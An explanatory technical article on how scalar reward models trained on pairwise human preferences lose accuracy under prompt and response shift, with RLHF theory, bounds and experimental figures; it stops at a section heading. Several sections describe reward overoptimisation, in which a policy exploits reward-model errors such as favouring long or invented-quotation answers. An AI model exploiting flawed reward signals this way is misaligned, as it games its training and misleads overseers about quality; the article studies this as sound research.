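# Distribution Shift and Data Needs of Scalar Reward Models Trained on Pairwise Human Preferences

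## What is a scalar reward model, and what counts as distribution shift?

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers fit the model to human choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as what makes one short poem better than another. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Post-training also includes imitation of example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

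A reward model can perform well on responses like the ones people compared but badly on others. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In RLHF, such differences arise at identifiable points in the pipeline.

### From human choices to a trained policy

Later work built on the recipe for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI released in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the first policy. In RLHF, the policy is the language model that writes the responses.

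The policy then writes two or more responses to each of a new set of prompts, and a person marks which is better. A prompt with two responses and a label for the preferred one is called a preference pair, or comparison. To save time, OpenAI showed its labellers between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so the team had to keep all the pairs from each prompt in the same training step. The number of pairs can therefore overstate how much information a dataset contains.

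A developer can use the trained reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No one labels these answers during training. Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy.

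### The Bradley–Terry model

A language model normally ends in a layer that converts its internal state into a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To make a reward model, developers take that layer off and put a linear layer with one output in its place. The network reads the prompt and the response together, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of the internal state at the last token. That sum is the score, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. (A reasoning judge, a later alternative, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict in text.)

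People supply choices and not scores, so the training needs some assumption about how the one gives rise to the other. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It takes the chance of preferring one response to be the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs, the loss

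−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the reward model scores one response 2.0 and the other 1.0, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is σ(1), or about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller preferred the first response and 1.31 if they preferred the second. In the latter case, training pushes the two scores towards each other. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, because the difference is still 1.

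The scores therefore have no natural zero. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states the general property that the data determine the score function only up to a constant shift. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant could differ from one prompt to the next without changing the loss. The model learns only score differences within a prompt, so a 7.0 on a cooking question and a 3.0 on a legal one do not tell us which answer is better. OpenAI set a zero point before reinforcement learning began by shifting the scores so that its contractors' example answers averaged 0.

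The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong about people's preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training in such a case still finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to those preferences, with closeness averaged over the pairs in the data. Even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, their guarantee of recovering the true preferences covers only comparisons that occur in the data distribution. This limit is harmless as long as the reward model keeps scoring the same kind of pair.

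### Pairwise accuracy and its ceiling

Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs that it ranks the same way as the human label. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) counts a pair as correct only if the preferred response gets a strictly higher score. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, so a pair ranked correctly by 0.01 counts as much as one ranked correctly by 10.

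Some of the gap between a reward model's accuracy and 100% comes from the labels rather than the model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) attributes errors in real preference data to disagreement between annotators, subjective judgement and cognitive bias. No function of the text alone can predict a label that depends on who was asked. The classic agreement figures, now of historical interest, come from InstructGPT. Its training labellers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a separate group, hired from the same vendors but without the screening test, agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money.

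If two labellers drawn at random agree 72.6% of the time, the best attainable accuracy on their labels is between 73% and 84%. Let q be the share of labellers who would choose the more popular response in a pair. Two labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a perfect predictor, which always picks the more popular response, matches a single labeller with probability q. The upper limit applies if q is the same for every pair, since 72.6% agreement then means a q of about 0.84. The lower limit applies if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, since the perfect predictor then matches a labeller only as often as another labeller would, which is 72.6% of the time.

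InstructGPT's reward models came close to the lower figure. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating the groups. Accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of labellers in the training set and 69.6% on those of the held-out group. The held-out groups came from the screened team, not the unscreened group with 77.3% agreement. OpenAI's public summary, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), took this as a sign that its models had not merely fitted their own labellers, but called for more work on wider groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

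So an accuracy of 70% on a new dataset means little by itself. Interpreting it requires knowing the same model's accuracy on familiar data and, ideally, how often people agree on the new pairs, since the new pairs may be harder or easier to tell apart.

### Gold rewards and KL divergence

Human labels are expensive and noisy, and some experiments need a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They treated its score as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs, a tenth of which they kept for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining labels. The score treated as true in such a setup is called the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)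 uses the same method, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

With a gold model, researchers can look up the "true" value of any response at any time, but the experiment is less realistic. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so their labels contained none of the disagreement described above, and a reward model could in principle reach 100% accuracy. Gold models are language models too, so they make mistakes, and the smaller models may well share some of them. An experiment of this kind measures departures from the gold model and doesn't show how far people would agree with it.

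One more quantity will be needed, a measure of how far a policy has moved from where it started. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, an initial policy π₀ and a trained policy π, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), over responses y sampled from π.

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two policies give every response the same probability. If training eliminates responses that held half of the original probability and doubles the probability of each remaining response, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

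Best-of-N also has a KL divergence from the original policy, even though the policy's weights never change, because the selected responses follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary samples. Gao and colleagues calculate it as log N − (N − 1)/N. It grows roughly with the logarithm of N, from about 0.6 nats at N = 4 to about 6 at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, so KL values from the two methods should not be compared directly.

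### Prompt shift and response shift

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the distribution of either can change. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) separate the two cases in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Under prompt shift, the prompts differ from those in the training pairs. Their example is a reward model trained on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which then had to rank summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same labellers annotated both sets, so a change of labellers cannot explain a fall in accuracy. Under response shift, the prompts come from the same distribution but the responses come from a different source. To test this, the researchers took prompts from the validation set of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and generated new responses with two versions of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, one of which had gone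 through further rounds of preference training. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using the same procedure as for the original pairs.

In practice, prompts and responses usually shift together. A news article, for example, calls for a different sort of summary from a Reddit post. LeVine and colleagues separated the two shifts by machine translation. They took English prompts and summaries and translated only the prompt, only the response, or both into French, Spanish or German. This isolates each factor but creates combinations that few users would produce.

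Prompt shift happens when users ask about things that the people who assembled the training prompts did not foresee. It is in a sense accidental, and a developer who can guess what users will ask can reduce it beforehand by collecting a wider range of prompts. Response shift is built into the pipeline, because the preference pairs come from the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, or from other models altogether, and reinforcement learning is meant to change that policy. Suppose the labellers somewhat favoured longer answers and the reward model learned this preference. The policy starts to write longer answers because they score higher, and after enough updates its answers may be longer than any the labellers saw. The unchanged reward model still scores these answers. A KL penalty slows this shift but cannot rule it out, because the policy has to diverge from its starting point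 to learn anything.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the problem before RLHF reached chatbots, calling for a reward model that stays accurate on states "the agent has never visited". In language models, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes the common case as a reward model that becomes inaccurate during training, as the current policy's responses move away from the older responses the reward model learned from. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that the scores may then become easier to exploit, and advises developers to watch for responses with unusually high reward and little independent support. If the policy exploits the scores, the result is overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

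Best-of-N sampling also causes distribution shift, even though the policy doesn't change. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples is an unusual response, and preference pairs made from a handful of ordinary samples per prompt will contain few like it.

Developers cannot collect labels on a future policy's responses because those responses do not exist yet. They can instead pause training, sample responses from the current policy (on-policy data), and have people label them. Ouyang and colleagues point out that labelling and training can alternate indefinitely, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised policies and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Each round of training produces a new policy, so even the newest labels are for responses from an earlier one.

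## Why can a well-fitted reward model misjudge new responses?

A reward model can match people's choices on held-out pairs about as well as the labels allow and still rank other responses wrongly. This can happen for three reasons. The training pairs may lack the differences between responses that matter later (missing coverage). The model may be unable to represent people's preferences with any choice of weights (misspecification). Or the training set may have too few pairs to estimate the weights well (sampling error).

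Real reward models probably suffer from sampling error, misspecification and missing coverage all at once, but only sampling error would disappear with unlimited labelled pairs of the same kind. A misspecified model would still converge to the best compromise for those pairs, which may be a poor one for other responses. If coverage is missing, quite different models would still fit the pairs equally well, however many were collected.

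### Two models that agree on every training pair

Suppose a reward model scores responses on only two features, adding one weight if a response is long and another if it is correct. Every training pair contains a long, correct response and a short, wrong one, and people choose the long, correct one 88% of the time.

Suppose each response gets a 1 or 0 for length and for correctness, and in every training pair the preferred response is long and correct while the other is short and wrong. With weights of 0 for length and 2 for correctness, the score difference is 2, which gives the preferred response a predicted probability of σ(2), or 88%. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give the same difference, so the two models have the same loss on every training pair and on every held-out pair of the same kind. But when a long, wrong response is compared with a short, correct one, the first model scores the correct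 response higher and the second scores the long one higher.

| Weights (length, correctness) | Predicted preference for long and correct over short and wrong | Predicted preference for long and wrong over short and correct |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 88% | 73% |

The training pairs determine only the sum of the weights on length and correctness. The standard error of that sum is about 0.1 with 1,000 pairs and about 0.01 with 100,000. Neither dataset determines the individual weights, so even −3 and 5 would fit.

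The data don't determine how the weight is split between correctness and length, so the split depends on the training procedure. The two features always differ together, so gradient descent from zero changes both weights by the same amount at every step and stops at (1, 1). If the network's internal state encodes length on a scale √3 times larger than correctness, the same procedure ends at the equivalent of (1.5, 0.5), with the larger weight on length. The feature encoded on the larger scale gets more of the credit, and that may well be length.

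Something similar happens in real networks. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards once a policy trains against them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) is closer to the length example because it used pairs constructed to isolate superficial features such as length and formatting. On average, these features correlated positively with the preferences of trained models (+0.36) and slightly negatively with those of people (−0.12).

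The way developers assemble pairs can create such correlations. If one language model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, every stylistic habit of the better model correlates with being preferred. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that misleading features are more likely when the pairs come from a few generator models than from a large and varied pool. Its experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Also for DPO, Moya and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), traced reliance on a misleading feature to how much more of it the preferred responses have on average and how strongly it correlates with the features people care about. Both quantities are as large as they can be in the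 length example. DPO uses a Bradley–Terry loss too, so the findings probably carry over to scalar reward models, though neither paper tests that.

### Perfect and imperfect correlation

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, borrow a condition from causal inference. A model can predict preferences for unseen text only if every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. If two features are perfectly correlated, their effects can't be separated. Real features seldom are, but when the correlation is strong, separating their effects takes a lot of data.

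Suppose now that 1% of the pairs in the length example compare a long, wrong response with a short, correct one, and that the true weights are 0 and 2. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, only 100 help separate the two weights. The developer can then estimate their sum to within about 0.03, but their difference only to within about 0.3. Estimating the difference as precisely as the sum would take about a million pairs. The missing coverage has become sampling error, but the error in the difference depends on the number of rare pairs and hardly at all on the total size of the dataset.

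Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested imperfect correlation on UltraFeedback, whose responses are scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and labelled all pairs by that formula. They then built training sets that differed in the correlation between the two scores, and tested the reward models on unseen pairs, some with the same correlation as in training and some with a negative one.

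| Correlation in training pairs | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 points |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 points |

Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly reveals the problem, since it falls by less than 2 points from the top of the table to the bottom. Correlation in training can't explain the 4.8-point gap at zero correlation, which probably arises because the negatively correlated pairs are harder. When one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, the two advantages partly cancel and the true rewards are closer together. Correlation in training roughly doubles the gap. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since the figure for UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the losses to limited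 data rather than to a failure that would persist with unlimited pairs.

In their other experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which labellers judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another. The reward models received the objective for each pair as an input. When the training data paired each objective only with its own prompts, all three model designs scored just below 55% on the swapped combinations (helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts, for example), barely better than guessing. The labels for the swapped combinations were synthetic, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. However, accuracy rose as the training data included more of the swapped combinations.

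### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues express coverage as a number and combine it with the difficulty of the test pairs to bound a reward model's accuracy. Write r* for the true score function. The margin of a pair is the difference between its true scores:

Δ*(x; y, y′) = r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′).

A reward model ranks two responses correctly if its error in estimating the difference between their true scores is smaller than that difference. An error of 0.5 will not change the order of two responses whose true scores differ by 2, but it may reverse two that differ by 0.1.

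Connectivity measures how far a good fit on the training pairs guarantees a good fit on the test pairs. Take any two score functions f and g that the model could represent, and write Δf and Δg for the score differences they assign to a pair. Compute how much these disagree on the training pairs, do the same on the test pairs, and divide. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take over all choices of f and g:

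λ = min over f, g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²].

λ is 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution. If λ is 0, there are two score functions that agree on every training pair but disagree at test time, as (0, 2) and (1.5, 0.5) do in the length example. The accuracy theorem uses a version of λ for test responses drawn independently of each other, which differs from this one only by a factor of two.

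The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

accuracy ≥ max over k > 0 of [ Pr(|Δ*| ≥ k) − D · Comp(n) / (k²λ) ].

The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least k. The second is an upper limit on how often the model's error reaches k. D is a constant, and Comp(n) grows with the model's flexibility and shrinks with the number of training pairs n, roughly as 1/√n. Any k gives a valid bound, so one chooses the k that gives the tightest bound.

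Suppose, for example, that 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, and that D · Comp(n) is 0.01. With a connectivity of 0.5, the bound guarantees 88% accuracy (0.90 − 0.02). With 0.05 it guarantees only 70%, with 0.01 it guarantees nothing, and with 0 no number of training pairs is enough. Raising the guarantee from 70% to 88% with the same kind of pairs would take a hundred times as many, because Comp(n) shrinks only as 1/√n. This rate is pessimistic, and a sharper analysis for linear models implies that about ten times as many would be enough.

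Connectivity has a simple form for a linear model, which multiplies a vector of features φ(x, y) by a vector of weights. Let Σ_train be the average of (φ − φ′)(φ − φ′)ᵀ over training pairs, where φ and φ′ are the feature vectors of the two responses, and define Σ_test likewise. Then λ is the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ_train Σ_test^(−1/2).

The matching eigenvector is the combination of features that varies least among the training pairs relative to the test pairs. In the length example, Σ_train is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is the direction in which length rises while correctness falls. If the link between length and correctness fails in a share ε of the training pairs and in half of the test pairs, then λ is 2ε, or 0.02 when ε is 1%.

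The bound assumes that the model can represent the true score function, that scores are bounded, and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It is also a worst-case bound. In simulations with 16 items and a small neural network, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. Choosing pairs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide enough.

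They then trained a linear reward model on real data, using frozen features from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF lean towards safety, SHP consists of Reddit answers, and UltraFeedback consists of general instructions. They always tested on the UltraFeedback test set, with new labels from a strong existing reward model.

| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
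|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beats the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits its much higher connectivity. UltraFeedback beats SHP with less connectivity and larger margins. These results agree with the theory, but two explanatory quantities can easily fit four datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The table gives the trained models' margins, whereas the theorem concerns the true margins, which nobody can observe. UltraFeedback's estimated connectivity to its own test set is about 0.0009, although the definition gives 1 for matching distributions. Much of that gap may come from estimating the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with thousands of dimensions from a limited sample, so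 the comparison between datasets is more informative than the absolute values. Whatever the explanation, the choice of dataset changed accuracy by 8 points with the same model and the same number of pairs. This accuracy measures agreement with another reward model, which may differ from agreement with people.

### When no setting of the weights is right

The bound above assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces people's preferences. Suppose instead that people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per 100 words. The starting policy writes answers of 100 or 200 words, and people prefer the longer one 82% of the time, so the best fit is +1.5 per 100 words. A later policy writes answers of 400 or 500 words, and people prefer the longer one only 18% of the time, so the best fit for these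 is −1.5. Collecting more labels on the starting policy's answers only brings the estimate closer to +1.5, which is wrong for the later policy's answers.

Including longer responses in the training data doesn't fix this model. If 1% of the training pairs compare 400 words with 500, the best single value moves from 1.5 to about 1.46, and the model still predicts that people will prefer the longer response 81% of the time. A model with an added squared-length term would get both cases right, given enough of those rare pairs.

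Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make this argument in general form. Let θ₁ be the weights with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the starting policy, and θₜ the weights with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the policy after t updates. Because θₜ is by definition the best choice for the later policy,

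Lₜ(θ₁) ≥ Lₜ(θₜ),

where Lₜ is the expected loss on the later policy's pairs. Training on more and more labels from the starting policy leads to θ₁, when the later policy needs θₜ. In statistical terms, the estimate is inconsistent: it converges to the wrong value. The direction in which reinforcement learning pushes the policy depends on the reward model, so in general that goes wrong too, and the policy may never reach the best one even with unlimited labels and unlimited training.

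A toy problem illustrates the process. An action is a point on a plane, the true reward has many peaks and troughs, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model is accurate near the starting policy. As the policy moves away, the model's accuracy drops, and the true reward rises for a while and then falls. The proposed remedy, importance weighting, gives more weight to old preference pairs that resemble what the current policy produces.

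The argument assumes that the true human reward lies outside what the model can express. Without this assumption, the true weights would have the lowest possible loss on every distribution. If the pairs also covered every possible response, no other weights would do as well (apart from shifts that leave every comparison unchanged), so θ₁ and θₜ would be equivalent and ordinary training would converge to the right answer. Ackermann and colleagues note that this coverage holds in principle, because a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability. A large enough network might therefore remove the problem. The inequality also doesn't show how big the loss is, and it might be tiny for a flexible network.

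Using a larger network to fix misspecification has two problems. First, it may worsen the coverage problem. A larger network can represent more score functions, and connectivity is a minimum over all of them, so enlarging the network can only lower connectivity or leave it unchanged. Second, a larger network does not help with circular preferences, which, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out, no scalar reward model can fully capture.

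*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an invented example with four responses, a, b, c and d. In it, people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. Across pairs with one response from {a, b} and one from {c, d}, the average log-odds favour {a, b}. Yet even with unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit all the choices give {a, b} a slightly lower average than {c, d}. The example proves that such a reversal can happen, but the paper does not claim that people have these preferences.

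Pukdee and colleagues measured the effect of misspecification in a simulation. With 131,072 training pairs, the model's predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the Bradley–Terry model held. When they altered the preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, the average error was 6.6 points and shrinking slowly. The version of their bound that allows for misspecification divides the mismatch on the training pairs by the connectivity, so a model that is slightly wrong on familiar pairs may be very wrong on poorly covered ones.

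It is still hard to tell how common misspecification is in real preference data. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits whenever the preferred and rejected responses are generated independently, given the prompt. They suggest suspecting misspecification when this independence clearly fails, for instance when someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one, but they know of no easy test for high-dimensional text.

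### How small errors become a bad policy

The remaining cause, sampling error, is the easiest to analyse. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is linear in d known features and that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Under these assumptions, the error in the weights estimated from n pairs scales as √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many pairs.

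Their error measure counts each direction in the space of weights only as much as the training pairs vary along it. In the length example, the weights (1.5, 0.5) differ from (0, 2) by (1.5, −1.5), and the training pairs never vary in that direction, so by this measure the difference is zero. The guarantee therefore holds even for a model that prefers long, wrong answers. The constant in front of √(d/n) also gets larger as score differences grow, because a label carries little information when nearly everyone agrees. Large margins make responses easier to rank, as Pukdee and colleagues found, but make the exact scores harder to estimate.

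Maximising the estimated reward makes the reward model's errors more harmful because it favours responses whose scores are too high. Responses that rarely appeared in comparisons have the least certain scores, and some of those scores will be too high by chance. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the policy that picks the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward for any number of comparisons greater than one, so more data of the same kind cannot bring the loss below that level.

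A cautious policy avoids this failure in the same example. It judges each option by the lowest reward that any weights plausible given the data would assign. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, this method needs the data to cover only the responses that a good policy would write, rather than all responses. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant, no method can improve on its rate in the worst case. They see their analysis as justifying penalties that keep a policy near its starting point. But their theory assumes fixed features, whereas developers usually train the whole network, and Zhu and colleagues concede that the cautious method may not be directly usable with neural networks.

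Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, do without linearity. They bound the gap between the average reward that a reward model predicts for a policy and the average true reward:

gap ≤ C × √(mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution).

The factor C is √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from the training distribution. C equals the square root of the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities, with the average taken over the training distribution.

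For example, suppose that for every prompt, one in 10,000 responses from the starting policy contains an invented quotation. The reward model overrates these responses by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and scores all others exactly right. Its root mean squared error is √(0.81/10,000) = 0.009, which looks excellent, and a test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about two such responses. If their true reward is 0.05, the model scores them at 0.95, and a policy trained to maximise the score may end up producing only responses of this kind. C is then 100, and the bound allows a gap of 100 × 0.009 = 0.9, which equals the actual gap. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point would be 9.2 nats, less than that of best-of-N with 60,000 samples.

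*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. The invented quotations are an example of low training error with high regret, since the training error is close to zero but the policy loses nearly all the reward it could have had. Ackermann and colleagues count the paper among the earlier works that trace overoptimisation to distribution shift.

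Tang and colleagues also split C into a prompt factor and a response factor, whose product is an upper limit on C. If a policy serves only a type of prompt that made up 1% of the training prompts, the prompt factor is 10. With the response factor of 100 from the example, C could be as high as 1,000. Prompt shift and response shift can therefore multiply each other's effect, although actual losses may be far smaller than the bound.

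The bound requires C to be finite, so it gives no guarantee for a policy whose responses had no chance of appearing in the training data. Developers also cannot easily calculate the bound, because its training error is the distance between the model's score and the true reward for each response. Pairwise labels fix only score differences within a prompt, so they do not normally reveal this distance, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

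## How much accuracy is lost on new prompts and other models' responses?

In theory, a reward model could lose no accuracy on unfamiliar pairs or fail completely, so the loss has to be measured experimentally. In the simplest experiments, which involve no policy training, researchers give a trained reward model pairs that differ from its training data in a known way and count how many it ranks correctly. The accuracy losses range from about 2 points for translated prompts to more than 80 for code with misleading comments.

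### Translated prompts and responses

In their translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues used an OpenAssistant reward model and a set of human comparisons of summaries. They kept the labels people had given the English text and averaged the results over French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
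| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. LeVine and colleagues did not test why responses mattered more, but one likely reason is that both responses in a pair share a prompt. If an unfamiliar prompt shifts both scores by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same, whereas a change to the responses can affect each score differently. The reward model may also have scored the summaries mostly on how they read, making little use of the original post. Even when the prompts were random words, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected.

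Some of the loss may come from labels that were right for the English summaries but are wrong for the translations. Translation software can blur the difference between two summaries or introduce a mistake into the better one. Prompts may matter more in mathematics, where a response can be right for one prompt and wrong for a nearly identical one.

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. A reward model's confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability it assigns to the response it ranks higher. LeVine and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Calibration was worse on translated responses but slightly better on translated prompts.

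A second experiment inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When only a few words in the responses were changed, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With many changes, confidence dropped sharply too, and calibration was better than on the original text. The researchers stress that random words don't represent any real shift, though the translation results resembled those with about 15% of words changed. If the pattern holds more widely, a reward model is most misleading on responses that are only slightly unfamiliar, which a policy probably produces often early in its training.

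A reward model's scores only weakly indicate whether a pair comes from a shifted distribution. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect shifted pairs from the size of the two scores, since familiar text tends to score higher. When both the prompt and the responses were in another language, the method rated a shifted pair as more unusual than an ordinary one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the threshold that correctly classified 95% of one kind of pair, it misclassified 60% of the other.

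### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A developer who downloads a reward model usually faces a bigger change than translation, because the prompts, responses and labellers may all be new. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of such changes with nine explicit reward models (three base models, each trained separately on three preference datasets). Accuracy averaged 77% on held-out pairs from the dataset a model was trained on and 66% on other datasets.

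Some datasets are harder than others, so holding the test set fixed and changing the training set gives a fairer comparison. The results for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, allow this.

| Training dataset | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

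On UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, training on a different dataset lowers accuracy by 11 to 16 points. The exception is Arena, a dataset of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback do as well there as those trained on Arena itself. UltraFeedback's size and variety may have made up for the shift, since it is many times larger than Arena, which supplied only about 22,000 pairs. Scores on HH-RLHF may be near random because its labellers judged some responses on harmlessness, and a reward model trained on ratings of general helpfulness would apply the wrong standard to those pairs.

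Lin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) can double as a reward model. The change that DPO makes to the policy's probabilities defines an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π_ref is the policy before DPO, and β is a constant, set to 0.03 in these experiments. A response gets a high implicit reward if DPO made it much more likely. The implicit reward is convenient because it needs no separate model, and some developers have used it to label new pairs for further training.

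Explicit and implicit reward models did equally well on data like their training data, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, but the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments on unfamiliar data. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit model was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at most. It was also less accurate when only the prompts or only the responses shifted. The few exceptions were with Gemma-2B, where the implicit model was about 1 point more accurate on UltraFeedback and Nectar (another chat dataset) after training on Arena, and on comparisons of summaries after training on HH-RLHF.

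The difference also affected policies trained with these reward models. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on new responses, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to choose the better and worse ones. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test reached 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Rewording, style and language

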